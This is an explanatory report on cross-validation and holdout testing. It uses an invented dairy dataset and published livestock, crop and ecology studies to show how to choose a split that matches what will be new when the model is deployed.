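# Cross-validation and holdout testing of predictive models for new populations and environments

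## What holdout testing and cross-validation do

A predictive model is a rule that uses measurements to guess something unknown, such as a patient's diagnosis or the health of a cow. Analysts fit the rule to past cases for which they have both the measurements and the answer. Holdout testing and cross-validation are the standard ways to estimate how well the rule will do on cases not used to fit it. In both, analysts set aside some of the data, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions for the set-aside cases with the known answers. Holdout testing does this once, while cross-validation repeats it with a different part set aside each time and averages the results.

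The choice of what to hold out matters most when a dataset is small and its rows are grouped, and livestock data usually have both problems. The worked example from here on is an invented dataset of 1,200 records from 300 cows, with 25 cows on each of 12 dairy farms and 4 records per cow, gathered over three seasons. Each record is one row of data and represents one milk sample. It holds measurements of the milk, which are the model's inputs, and a laboratory measurement of the ketone concentration in the cow's blood, which is the outcome to predict. Ketones are compounds that build up when a cow draws too heavily on her body fat. A vet can also use the concentration to classify the cow as having ketosis or not.

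### Why the error on the training data is too low

The training data are the records to which the analyst fits the model. The model's error on these records makes it look more accurate than it is. For example, suppose three cows give 24, 30 and 36 kilograms of milk a day, and the model predicts their average, 30, for any cow. Its predictions for these three cows are wrong by 6, 0 and 6 kilograms, so its mean squared error on the training data is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24.

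The average of three numbers is the single prediction with the smallest mean squared error on those numbers. If the true average of the whole herd is 28, predicting 28 gives a mean squared error of 28 on these three cows, higher than their own average gives, although 28 is the better prediction for the herd. The fitted average partly reflects how these three cows happen to differ from the herd, which lowers the training error but makes predictions for the herd worse.

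If yields scatter around the true average with variance σ², predicting with the average of n cows gives an expected squared error of σ²(1 − 1/n) on those cows and σ²(1 + 1/n) on a new cow. The first error is half the second with three cows, and the two are nearly equal with 1,200 because this model estimates only one number. In ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, the expected training error is σ²(1 − p/n), so a model with 400 coefficients fitted to 1,200 records has an expected training error a third below the irreducible noise variance.

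Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, measured the gap between training error and true error by simulation, where the true error can be known. Each trial had 14 cases in two classes and five predictors, only one of which differed between the classes. A linear rule fitted to those cases misclassified 7.2% of them on average, and 25.0% of new cases. Even the best possible rule would misclassify about 16% of new cases in that set-up, so the training error was lower than any rule's true error could be. With 20 cases, the two rates were closer, at 9.9% and 21.9%. *Cross-validation*, in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case of a model that merely repeats the answers in its training data, which would score perfectly on that data but predict nothing useful on new data.

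### Expected error, and the estimate of it

To define the error that matters, start with a loss L(y, ŷ), a number for how bad the prediction ŷ is when the truth is y. For a concentration it might be the squared difference. For a yes-or-no outcome it might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error of a fitted model f̂ on new cases is then

$$\mathrm{Err} = E\,[\,L(Y, \hat f(X))\,]$$

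where X and Y are the inputs and outcome of a new record, and E is the average over all the records that might turn up in the target setting: the animals, farms and times on which people will actually use the model. Nobody can compute Err, because nobody has those records yet.

Cross-validation replaces them with records that the analyst does have. Divide the n records into parts, and write f̂⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ for the model fitted without the part that contains record i. The estimate is the average loss over the held-out records:

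$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\ \hat f^{(-i)}(x_i)\big)$$

For the three cows, each part can be one cow. Without the first cow, the other two average 33, which is 9 more than her value of 24. Without the second, the average is 30, which equals her value. Without the third, it is 27, which is 9 less than her value of 36. The cross-validation estimate of the mean squared error is (81 + 0 + 81)/3 = 54, compared with a training error of 24.

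If anything, 54 is a little high, because each prediction was based on two cows and the final model will be based on three. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, noticed the same effect when leaving out one case at a time and thought this conservatism possibly "a small price to pay" for the gain in realism. In this report, training-size bias means the error in a score that arises because the tested models had less data than the final one.

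After cross-validation, the analyst normally refits the model on all n records and uses that version, which has not itself been tested. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that the cross-validation estimate tracks the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, not the error of that particular model. In the narrower reading of *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction* (2026), the direct target is the average error of the models fitted on the subsamples, and people commonly assume that this differs negligibly from the final model's error. On either reading, the score describes a fitting procedure used with a certain amount of data more than it describes one set of fitted coefficients.

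### Five ways to hide records

*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) defines every cross-validation estimate as an average of holdout estimates, with variants that differ only in how they split the data. The descriptions below treat the 1,200 records as separate items, ignoring for now that they come from 300 cows.

In a holdout test with 1,200 records, the analyst might set aside 240 at random, fit the model to the other 960, predict the outcomes of the 240 and average the loss. This takes only one fit, but the score depends on which 240 records were drawn, and the fit uses 240 fewer records than the final model could.

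In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the records and splits them into k equal parts, called folds. With 1,200 records and k = 10, each fold has 120 records. The analyst sets aside the first fold, fits the model to the other 1,080 records, and predicts the outcomes for the 120. The analyst then returns that fold to the training data and repeats the process with each remaining fold, fitting the model from scratch each time. After ten fits, every record has exactly one prediction, from a model fitted without it.

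Repeated k-fold cross-validation runs the whole procedure R times, reshuffling the records each time. Five repeats of ten-fold cross-validation take 50 fits, still on 1,080 records each, and averaging the results removes some of the variation caused by how the records happened to be split. Kuhn and Johnson's *Resampling* recommends about five repeats of ten-fold when the training set is not large. The repeats reuse the same cows, though, so they add no new evidence about cows in general.

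Repeated random splitting, also known as Monte Carlo cross-validation, performs a holdout B times with a new random draw each time. The analyst can set the number of fits and the share of hidden records separately, whereas in k-fold cross-validation k fixes both. However, records are tested unevenly. With ten splits that each hide 20% of the records, a given record has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of never being in a test set. About 130 of the 1,200 records would go untested, while others would be tested three or four times.

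Leave-one-out is k-fold cross-validation with k equal to the number of records. With 1,200 records, it takes 1,200 fits, each trained on 1,199 records and tested on the remaining one. This nearly eliminates training-size bias. It can take a lot of computing, although for least-squares regression a shortcut formula gives all 1,200 held-out errors from a single fit. Hiding every possible pair of records instead would take 719,400 fits, so few people go beyond leave-one-out in this way.

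| Scheme | Number of fits | Records in each fit | Fits and records per fit, n = 1,200 | How often each record is in a test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, 20% hidden | 1 | 0.8n | 1 fit on 960 | once for a fifth of them, never for the rest |
| k-fold, k = 10 | k | n(k − 1)/k | 10 fits on 1,080 | once |
| Repeated k-fold, k = 10, R = 5 | R × k | n(k − 1)/k | 50 fits on 1,080 | five times |
| Repeated random splitting, B = 10, 20% hidden | B | 0.8n | 10 fits on 960 | twice on average, some never |
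| Leave-one-out | n | n − 1 | 1,200 fits on 1,199 | once |

These counts leave out the final refit on all the data and any extra fits for tuning. The schemes also differ in bias and variance, which matters most on small datasets.

### The usual scores

Papers seldom report the raw average loss. Four measures cover most of the livestock literature, the first two for numerical outcomes and the others for yes-or-no ones:

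- Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth, in the units of the outcome.
- R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for: 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average outcome.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive record gets a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance.
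- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive records that the model flags).

Some papers report a squared correlation as R², but the two can differ greatly. The leave-one-out predictions for the three cows were 33, 30 and 27, against true yields of 24, 30 and 36. Their squared correlation is 1, because the predictions decrease in an exact straight line as the true yields increase. R² by the formula above is −1.25, so these predictions are worse than using the overall average for every cow.

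The folds create a second ambiguity, because an analyst can either compute a score in each fold and average the k scores, or pool all the held-out predictions and compute one score. The two methods agree for a plain average loss with equal folds, but they can differ for other measures. For example, two equal folds with mean squared errors of 4 and 16 have root mean squared errors of 2 and 4, which average 3, while pooling gives √10, about 3.16. Kuhn and Johnson average by fold. In their example, a logistic regression on 38,809 dating-site profiles, the ten AUC values ran from 0.83 to 0.854 with a mean of 0.839. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, prefer pooling because a reader can then recompute every measure from one table of counts. The scikit-learn documentation warns against pooling because the predictions come from several different models. This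 matters most for AUC, which depends on how records rank against each other, so pooling can distort it if one model's scores run higher than another's. In leave-one-out cross-validation, R² and AUC have to be computed from pooled predictions because they have no meaning for a single record.

### Origins

Testing a predictor on held-out data is older than cross-validation. Stone traces it to Larson, who in 1931 randomly split a sample in an educational study to see how far a correlation shrank on fresh data. In the 1960s several people moved from a single split to holding out each case in turn, and Stone credits Mosteller and Tukey (1968) with the first clear general statement. Stone's own paper, which he read to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973, used the method both to choose a predictor and to assess it. He preferred the word "assessment" because "validation" had "a ring of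 excessive confidence about it". Seymour Geisser arrived at the same idea independently. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), he argued that statisticians should worry less about unobservable parameters and more about predictions that someone can check, if only "a sly client withholding a random portion of the data". His version could hold out several observations at a time, and Arlot and Celisse credit him with k-fold cross-validation. According to UCL Department of Statistical Science's *A little more than half a century ago* (2024), citations of Stone's paper have since spread from statistics journals to chemometrics and then to general science.

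### The assumption they share

All five schemes assume that the hidden records represent future ones. According to Arlot and Celisse, this requires that all the records come from the same distribution and that the training records be independent of the test records. They see these few requirements as the method's great strength, because the same procedure then works for almost any model.

In the dairy dataset both conditions are in doubt. If the model will serve the same 12 farms next month, hidden records from those farms are reasonable substitutes for the future ones, provided the feed and the season do not change much. If the plan is to sell the model to a farm in another region, no record in the dataset comes from there, and hiding more records or hiding them more often cannot supply one. The lack of independence is less obvious. The four records from one cow resemble each other, as do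 the records from one farm, and a random split will usually hide one of a cow's records and leave others in the training data. The scikit-learn documentation says that the textbook assumption "rarely holds in practice" and advises a grouped split for such data, which keeps all the records of a cow or a farm on the same side. Baygin and colleagues point out that repeating the wrong kind of split makes the score more stable, but the score still estimates performance on the wrong task.

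## Deciding what will be new, and which records to keep together

A split can imitate the target setting only after the analyst has decided what will be new there. Baygin and colleagues put this step before choosing a method in their October 2026 tutorial: "Decide first what will genuinely be new at deployment". They distinguish the shape of the split, such as a single holdout or ten folds, from the unit that has to stay whole, which might be a record, a patient, a recording session, a device or a hospital. Analysts easily confuse the two, but even a simple holdout can be sound if it keeps the right unit whole. The tutorial applies the rule to eight scenarios. Seven use numbers constructed for teaching, so they show how the rule works but not how much it matters in real studies.

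For the dairy model, a cow, farm or season is known if the training data include some of its records with laboratory ketone values. A farm that has sent in milk samples for years but never a blood sample is therefore still new.

### Four targets on the dairy data

If a vet already takes blood from every cow and wants the model to replace some of the later tests on the same animals, each cow's earlier records will be available when the model is used, so they belong in the training data. The matching split trains on each cow's first three records and tests on her last. A random split of records is similar, but it also trains on some records taken after the ones it tests on. Baygin and colleagues accept record-level splits for this kind of personal prediction, but not for claims about new subjects.

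If the model will instead serve young cows joining the same 12 herds, the matching split is a grouped split by cow. With five folds, each fold holds 60 cows and all their records. Putting five cows from every farm into each fold keeps 20 cows from each farm in the training data. Random folds could leave one farm with few training cows, which would move the score closer to the score for new farms.

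A company that plans to sell the model to other farms needs leave-one-farm-out cross-validation. For each of the 12 farms, the analyst trains the model without any of that farm's 25 cows and then tests it on them, which gives one score per farm. The spread of these scores is useful because a buyer has one farm and cares little about the average.

Finally, the same 12 farms might use the model next year, when the feed and the weather will differ. To test for this, the analyst trains on earlier seasons and tests on a later one. Some cows will have records in both sets, which is right if the same cows will still be there next year. If most of them will have been replaced by then, the analyst should also remove the test cows' earlier records from the training data.

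The table assumes that the records are spread evenly, with 400 in each season. Its last row combines two kinds of novelty.

| What will be new | Matching split | Training records in each fit | Test records in each fit | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of known cows | Hide each cow's last record | 900, the first three of every cow | 300, one per cow | 1 |
| Cows on known farms | Grouped split by cow, five folds | 960, from 240 cows on all 12 farms | 240, from the other 60 cows | 5 |
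| Farms | Leave-one-farm-out | 1,100, from 11 farms | 100, from the remaining farm | 12 |
| Seasons | Forward split by season | 400 from season 1, then 800 from seasons 1 and 2 | 400 from season 2, then 400 from season 3 | 2 |
| Farm and season together | Leave out one farm and one season | About 733, from 11 farms in two seasons | About 33, from one farm in one season | 36 |

### Splitting forward in time

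Leaving out each season in turn would give three test seasons instead of two, but two of the three fits would train on data gathered after the test season. A forward split avoids this by training only on earlier seasons. It has drawbacks on a short dataset, because season 1 can never be a test season and the fit that predicts season 2 has only 400 records. That is a third of what the final model will have, so the season 2 score may be heavily biased by the small training set.

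According to *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026), forecasters widely hold that a credible test needs observations more recent than the training data. The paper reports that earlier comparisons of splitting methods for forecasts looked at one series at a time or at series linked by location, and it identifies none for a single model trained jointly on many series. One model fitted to the sensor signals of 300 cows is an example of this less studied case.

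The time order of records can matter over seconds as well as seasons. In *Improved Pig Behavior Analysis Through Strategic Data Preprocessing Framework in Machine Learning*, Ranjan, Bharadwaj and colleagues recorded two pigs with ear-tag motion sensors over 24 days and cut the signal into short windows, each labelled with a behaviour. A pig that is eating now was probably walking to the feeder a moment ago, so neighbouring windows resemble each other. They therefore tested on the latest windows instead of a random selection. Their best model reached 95.6% accuracy, but that figure applies only to later hours of the same two pigs, because a split by time alone can't estimate accuracy on other pigs.

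Forward splits often need a gap between the training and test periods. Without one, overlapping sensor windows would put part of the same signal in both the last training window and the first test window. A gap also matters when outcomes arrive late. If the laboratory takes a week to return ketone values, the past week's results are not available on the day of the prediction, so the training data should stop a week before the test data begin.

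Some uses are not forecasts at all. Filippi, Han and Bishop (2024), in *On crop yield modelling, predicting, and forecasting and addressing the common issues*, criticise studies that fit and validate a yield model within one season and then call the result a forecast. Such a score greatly overstates the model's value for a decision like mid-season fertilising. Their own experiments used 160 wheat yield maps from ten years on neighbouring Australian farms, and separated four uses:

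- forecasting yield in the middle of the season
- forecasting yield late in the season
- estimating a past season's yield for a field with no yield data from that season
- estimating a past season's yield for a field with partial data, for example because only one of two harvesters carried a yield monitor

In the last case, data from the same field and season belong in the training set because they will be available when someone uses the model. The dairy equivalent is estimating ketones for cows that the vet missed during last month's visit.

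### A new farm in a new season

If a company fits the model this year and sells it next year to a farm outside the dataset, both the farm and the season will be new. To imitate this, the analyst lays out the data as a grid of 12 farms by 3 seasons, which gives 36 cells of about 33 records each. To test on farm 5 in season 3, for example, the cells divide like this:

| | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 |
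|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 5 | dropped (1 cell) | dropped (1 cell) | test (1 cell) |
| The 11 other farms | train (11 cells) | train (11 cells) | dropped (11 cells) |

Data from 12 farms over three seasons form 36 cells, one for each farm in each season. To test predictions for a new farm in a new season, the analyst holds out one cell, such as farm 5 in season 3, and trains the model on the 22 cells from other farms in other seasons. The analyst leaves out the remaining 13 cells, which are farm 5's other two seasons and the other 11 farms' season 3 records, because training on them would give the model data from the test farm or the test season. The analyst repeats this for each of the 36 cells.

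Dropping 13 cells leaves about 733 records for each fit, compared with 1,100 in leave-one-farm-out, so the training-size bias is likely to be larger. The analyst should therefore drop only data that won't be available when the model is used. If the company will take blood samples on its existing farms every season before it serves a new farm, the 11 season 3 cells should stay in the training data, and the split becomes leave-one-farm-out again.

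Some of the 36 tests train on later seasons to predict earlier ones. If the analyst also wants strict time order, the 12 tests in season 3 stay the same, the 12 in season 2 have only 11 training cells each, and the 12 in season 1 have no earlier data to train on.

### The same choice in plant breeding

Plant breeders have standard names for these combinations. They use a grid with varieties in the rows and environments in the columns, where an environment is one location in one year. In real trials most of the grid is empty. *Utility of Climatic Information via Combining Ability Models to Improve Genomic Prediction* (Jarquin, de Leon and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,481 maize hybrids and 30 environments, but only 19.3% of the possible combinations had been grown. Breeders want to predict results for the rest, and for varieties and environments not yet in the grid.

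| Scheme | Variety | Environment | What the analyst hides | Nearest dairy equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV2 | known | known | scattered combinations of variety and environment | some records of known cows |
| CV1 | new | known | every record of some varieties | new cows on known farms |
| CV0 | known | new | every record of one environment | known cows in a new season |
| CV00 | new | new | some varieties in one environment, dropping their other records and the rest of that environment | a new farm in a new season |

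*Improving genomic prediction in wheat with random regression models* credits CV1 and CV2 to Burgueño and colleagues and CV0 to Jarquín and colleagues. *Near‐infrared reflectance spectroscopy phenomic prediction can perform similarly to genomic prediction* used 146 maize hybrids in each of four environments, or 584 records. Its CV1 and CV2 splits both train on 464 records, from 116 hybrids in each environment. In CV1 the 30 hidden hybrids are the same in every environment, while in CV2 they differ, so a hybrid hidden in one environment usually has training records from another. A CV00 split of the same data would train on 116 hybrids in three environments (348 records), test on the other 30 in the fourth, and drop the remaining 206 records.

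CV2 is the easiest task because the model can use the same variety's results in other environments and other varieties' results in the same environment. In CV1, accuracy depends mostly on how closely the new varieties are related to the old ones, according to *Genome‐enabled prediction for sparse testing in multi‐environmental wheat trials*.

Acharya, Garcia‐Abadillo and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction norm modeling of high‐dimensional genomic and environmental data improves prediction accuracy*, tested all four schemes on more than 3,200 wheat lines in 25 environments. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and observed values. The best accuracy was 0.55 in CV2, 0.41 in CV1 and 0.45 in CV0. These figures are for different traits (grain density, yield and plant height), so they do not show that CV0 is easier than CV1. In CV00, accuracy was only 0.10 to 0.20 across the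 traits. A breeder who relied on the CV2 score would therefore greatly overestimate the model's accuracy for new lines in new environments.

Names such as CV1 and CV2 are not reliable enough to use alone. *Multi-variant GWAS and genomic prediction dissect the genetic architecture underlying tomato fruit* swaps these two, so that its CV1 predicts known varieties in known environments and its CV2 predicts new varieties. Livestock papers have no such standard names, and some do not report the split. Bresolin and Dórea (2020), in *Infrared Spectrometry as a High-Throughput Phenotyping Technology to Predict Complex Traits*, could not list a validation method for some of the cattle studies they reviewed because the papers had not fully described one. It is safest to state plainly what was new in the test data.

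### Groups that are easy to miss

The dairy dataset has columns for cow, farm and season. Other groups may have no column, and the analyst then has to ask the people who collected the data about them.

One bull can have daughters on many farms through artificial insemination, so leave-one-farm-out cross-validation may put half-sisters in both the training and test sets. That is a fair test if future farms will buy semen from the same bulls. If the model will be used in a different breeding population, the analyst should hold out all the daughters of a bull together.

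Housing and laboratory work also create groups. Guo, Sarup and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolomic-genomic prediction realizes small increases in accuracy of estimated breeding values*, studied daily weight gain in 8,174 pigs. Their model had separate terms for the pen and the litter, and a laboratory had analysed the blood samples in four batches over more than a year. Breeders record some expensive traits, such as feed efficiency, only at a central test station, but they want predictions for pigs in the breeding herds. To test this case, Guo and colleagues trained on the station's males and tested on females in the herds. With genetic data alone, the accuracy of the predicted breeding values was 0.60, compared with 0.87 in random five-fold cross-validation. Some of that gap may come from the smaller training set, about 4,000 pigs instead of 6,500, and the two groups also differed in sex,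 but 0.60 is the relevant accuracy for a breeder who has only station data.

Records can also be grouped by instrument, which is easy to overlook. Baygin and colleagues point out that device settings and laboratory reference ranges can reveal a site even when the dataset has no site variable. Suppose one laboratory measured blood ketones for farms 1 to 6 and another for farms 7 to 12. In leave-one-farm-out testing, the training data always include five other farms that used the test farm's laboratory. If future farms will use a third laboratory, a better test is to train on one laboratory's 600 records and predict the other's. Doing this in both directions gives only two tests, too few to describe laboratories in general. Baygin and colleagues make a similar point about a study with three hospitals, where leaving out each one is a valuable test of transfer but cannot describe hospitals in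 general.

Some groups are nested within others, and some cross. Cows are nested within farms, so splitting by farm keeps each cow's records together unless farms sell cows to each other. Farms cross seasons, and bulls cross farms because a bull can have daughters on several. When groups cross, the analyst can drop records, as in the farm-season grid, or merge groups that share something. For example, if farms 3 and 4 share a set of sensor collars, they can count as one farm. Merging fails when it joins all the groups into one, as it would if a few popular bulls had daughters on all 12 farms, because no separate group is left to test on.

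Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, suggest finding out which groups matter by first fitting a model with terms for the nested groups and no predictors. This shows how much of the variation lies between farms, between cows and within cows. They advise splitting the data at least at the level with the most variation.

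They also checked their choice afterwards in an example using satellite positions from 43 female elk in Canada. When they split the positions at random, the model appeared outstanding. When they kept all of an animal's positions in one fold, the score was notably lower and varied more between folds. Requiring animals in different folds to live in separate areas as well did not lower the score further, so they concluded that the individual was the right unit for splitting the data.

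An analyst can run the same check on the dairy data by changing from a split by cow to a split by farm. If the score falls, the model predicts less well on farms it wasn't trained on. The split by cow can still suit a model that will only serve those 12 farms.

### The dispute over blocked splits

Ecologists have long argued about whether to hold out whole blocks of data, mostly when testing models that make maps. Such a model predicts something like forest biomass at every point in a region from satellite and climate data. Places near each other tend to be alike, as cows on one farm are, so a blocked split puts neighbouring points together in either the training set or the test set. Leave-one-farm-out is a blocked split in which each farm is a block.

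Roberts and colleagues recommend blocking wherever data have this kind of structure, even if the model already allows for it. In one of their simulations they created 100 artificial landscapes, fitted a model to each, and took its average error on the other 99 as the true error. Random cross-validation greatly underestimated this error, while blocked versions came closer to it. However, blocking can make the score too pessimistic. If a block contains all the cold places, for example, the model has to predict cold places after training only on warm ones, even if it will have data from both when it is used. To limit this, they advise making blocks no larger than necessary and spreading the range of conditions evenly across folds. They accept random splits when a model will only predict for the same places, times and individuals it was trained on.

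Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) made the strongest objection in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argue that the best test of a map is a probability sample, a set of test points chosen so that every location had a known chance of selection. The average error at these points is an unbiased estimate for the whole map, however alike neighbouring points are. Random selection provides the independence, so the analyst doesn't need to keep test points far from training points.

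Wadoux and colleagues compared ways of estimating a model's error on a biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 kilometre area of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training points, fitted a model, estimated its error with each method, and repeated this 500 times. When the points were spread randomly or evenly over the area, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased, and the two spatial methods gave error estimates that were much too high. One of these methods removed all training points within 350 kilometres of the test point, a circle that covers about a quarter of the map when it lies fully inside the map. When the training points were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, as they acknowledge.

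The two experiments conflict less than the papers' recommendations do, because Roberts and colleagues measured the true error on other landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the same map that the training points came from. Each validation method did well when it matched the model's intended use.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reach a similar conclusion after rerunning the Amazon experiment. They note how much the choice can matter in practice: for a global map of nematode worms, R² was 0.46 with a random split and 0.19 with a spatial one. They added a moderately uneven sample and a case in which the model had to predict an entirely separate region. Their preferred method builds the folds in three steps:

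1. For every place where the model will be used, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
2. Make many candidate sets of folds, from fully random to fully clustered, and measure the distance from each hidden point to the nearest remaining training point.
3. Choose the set of folds whose distances best match those from step 1.

With a random sample, this method produces something close to a random split, and with a clustered sample it moves towards a blocked split. It gave reliable estimates in every case except the separate region, where both it and blocking were too optimistic. Linnenbrink is also the method's lead author, so a test by another group would add to the evidence. A simpler alternative is to weight the scores. If 70% of next year's records will come from new cows on the current farms and 30% from new farms, the analyst can multiply the mean squared errors from the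 new-cow and new-farm splits by 0.7 and 0.3 and add the results.

For the dairy data, the objection to blocking is strong if the model will be used only on the same 12 farms. Leave-one-farm-out would then overstate the error, and a split by cow or by record fits better. The objection is weak if the model will be used on other farms. The 1,200 records come from only 12 farms, which is an extreme case of clustered sampling, and Wadoux and colleagues themselves found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered samples. They suspected that leaving out whole clusters would overstate the error on their map, but part of that map lay close to the training clusters. Cows on a new farm are all outside the 12 training farms, so that concern mostly doesn't apply.

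Holding out a single farm can still force the model to extrapolate. If only one of the 12 farms keeps Jersey cows, the model tested on that farm will have trained on no Jerseys, although the final model will have trained on some. The analyst can report that farm's score separately instead of letting it lower the average.

It is harder to decide how to measure distance between farms. Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026) say in *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* that it is still unclear whether to separate folds by distance on the ground or by differences in the predictor variables. Using predictor variables seems more sensible for dairy farms, since neighbouring farms with different breeds and feed may have less in common than distant farms with similar breeds and feed. But this approach can only account for recorded differences.

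## Why a random split overstates performance when records share animals, farms or seasons

When a random split leaves other records from the same cow, farm and season in the training data, the model can predict the test records partly from characteristics of that cow, farm and season that will be different on another farm. How much this raises the score depends on how much of the variation in the outcome comes from differences between farms, differences between cows and other sources.

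### A worked example with four parts

Write the ketone concentration in one record as a sum:

$$y = s(x) + f + a + e$$

The transferable signal s(x) is the part that the milk measurements x predict in the same way on every farm. The farm effect f is how far ketones on a whole farm run above or below s(x), for example because of the feed. The animal effect a is the same kind of offset for one cow, and all four of her records share it. The noise e changes from record to record, and nothing in the data predicts it. Statisticians call this a mixed model with random intercepts. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, use a version with one level of groups to work out when cross-validation gives the right answer.

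Suppose the four parts vary independently, with variances of 3, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 10. The best possible prediction includes every part the model can learn from the training data, and its mean squared error is the total variance of the remaining parts. For a new farm, the model can learn only s(x), so the error is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and R² is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For a new cow on a known farm, the model can also include the farm effect, so the error falls to 2 + 2 = 4 and R² rises to 0.6. For a new record of a known cow, it can include the cow's own effect too, so the only error is the noise variance of 2 and R² is 0.8.

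| What is new | Parts the model can predict | Mean squared error | Best R² | R² with the 1,200 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | s(x) | 7 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Cow on a known farm | s(x), f | 4 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| Record of a known cow | s(x), f, a | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The last column assumes that the model has learned s(x) exactly but has to estimate the farm and animal effects from the limited training records. Twenty cows are enough to estimate a farm effect almost exactly. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each cow has only three other records, and their average contains noise with a variance of 2/3, so the model recovers about three-quarters of the variance between cows. A random split could therefore give an R² of about 0.75 for a model that can't exceed 0.3 on a new farm.

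The model's R² may not reach 0.3 on a new farm. Suppose it matches each cow there to the training cow with the most similar measurements and adds that cow's farm and animal effects to its prediction. These effects are unrelated to the new cow's true ones. The squared difference between two unrelated farm effects averages 3 + 3 = 6, and between two unrelated animal effects 2 + 2 = 4. Noise adds 2, so the mean squared error is 12 and R² is −0.2, worse than predicting the overall average for every cow.

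Rabinowicz and Rosset give a general formula for this gap. For squared error, it is twice the difference between the covariance of prediction and outcome in cross-validation and the same covariance in the target setting, with the features held fixed in both. In the example, these covariances are 5 (the farm and animal variances combined) and 0, so the gap is 10, the difference between 2 and 12. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the formula to other measures of error, including the share of wrong classifications. Both methods add an estimate of the gap to the ordinary cross-validation score. The estimate usually relies on an assumed model of how the records are related, so a grouped split is simpler when the data allow one.

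The R² of 0.3 for new farms is calculated from the pooled records of all farms. The outcome varies less within one farm because all the cows there share f. If s(x) varies as much within a farm as between farms, the variance within a farm is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, the same as the average squared error. The 12 R² values from leave-one-farm-out, each calculated within one farm, would then average about zero. The predictions would still help to rank the cows on a farm, since their squared correlation with the outcome there would be 3/7, or 0.43.

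### How the features give away the farm and the cow

The dairy model can use the farm effect without a farm column, as long as records from the same farm have similar values in the other columns.

Records from one animal's sensor collar can share features unrelated to its behaviour. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Handcrafted Features Versus Learned Representations for IMU-Based Goat Behavior Classification*, recorded 19 goats with motion sensors on their collars. Each collar sat at a slightly different angle, which changed how gravity registered on the sensor's three axes and added an offset to every window of signal from that goat. The researchers did not measure or correct these offsets. Labelling can also vary by animal. Five observers each labelled a separate set of goats, so any habit of one observer affected only that set. *Identification of reindeer fine-scale foraging behaviour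 using tri-axial accelerometer data* describes correcting for collar rotation by rotating the signal back mathematically or by using only the total size of the acceleration, which is the same at any angle but discards some information about the movement.

Milk spectra record how much infrared light a sample absorbs at each wavelength, and they can carry at least three clues to the farm. The first is the spectrometer, because two instruments can give slightly different readings for the same milk and a farm normally sends its samples to the same laboratory. The second is the ration, which changes the milk and tends to be the same for all the cows on a farm. In *Methodological guidelines*, Coppa, Vanlierde and colleagues (2022) worked with diets that altered both the cows' methane output and the way they made milk, so a spectrum could reflect the diet as well as the methane. The third clue is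 breed. In *Comparison of Single-Breed and Multi-Breed Training Populations for Infrared Predictions*, models trained only on Brown Swiss cows predicted worst for Holsteins, and those trained on mixed sets that included Holsteins predicted best. Diet and breed can themselves affect ketones, but a model trained on 12 farms may also attribute the rest of a farm's offset to them, and another farm with the same breed and ration will have a different offset.

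Flexible models can use clues to a record's source more fully than simple ones. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. A simple rule that calls everyone above some speed healthy classifies at most three of the four correctly. A flexible model can learn a separate range for each person, and if each person contributes ten records, a random split gives it 100% accuracy. Holding out whole people gives roughly 50%, no better than guessing.

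A study of 40 dairy cows shows a similar pattern in real data, with exceptions. Shafiullah, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Insufficient Herbage Allowance*, used noseband and leg sensors to predict whether a cow on pasture was getting enough grass. When they changed from holding out whole cows to a random split, the AUC of a logistic regression rose from 0.76 to 0.85. The AUC rose further for three methods that are more flexible, from 0.76 to 0.88 for random forest, from 0.74 to 0.88 for a support vector machine, and from 0.72 to 0.88 for boosted trees. But naive Bayes stayed at 0.81, and k-nearest neighbours fell from 0.78 to 0.73, although it might have been expected to gain most because it predicts directly from the most similar stored records.

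The ranking of the methods also depended on the split. Boosted trees tied for best on the random split but were the worst on new cows, where naive Bayes was the best. An analyst who picked a model by its random-split score would have chosen badly for new cows.

### When the label follows the group

In the worked example the outcome varies between the records of one cow, but many outcomes, such as a diagnosis that holds throughout the study, are the same in all of an animal's records. A model that can identify the animal can then predict the diagnosis from that animal's training records, so it can score perfectly on a random split even if the features contain no information about the disease.

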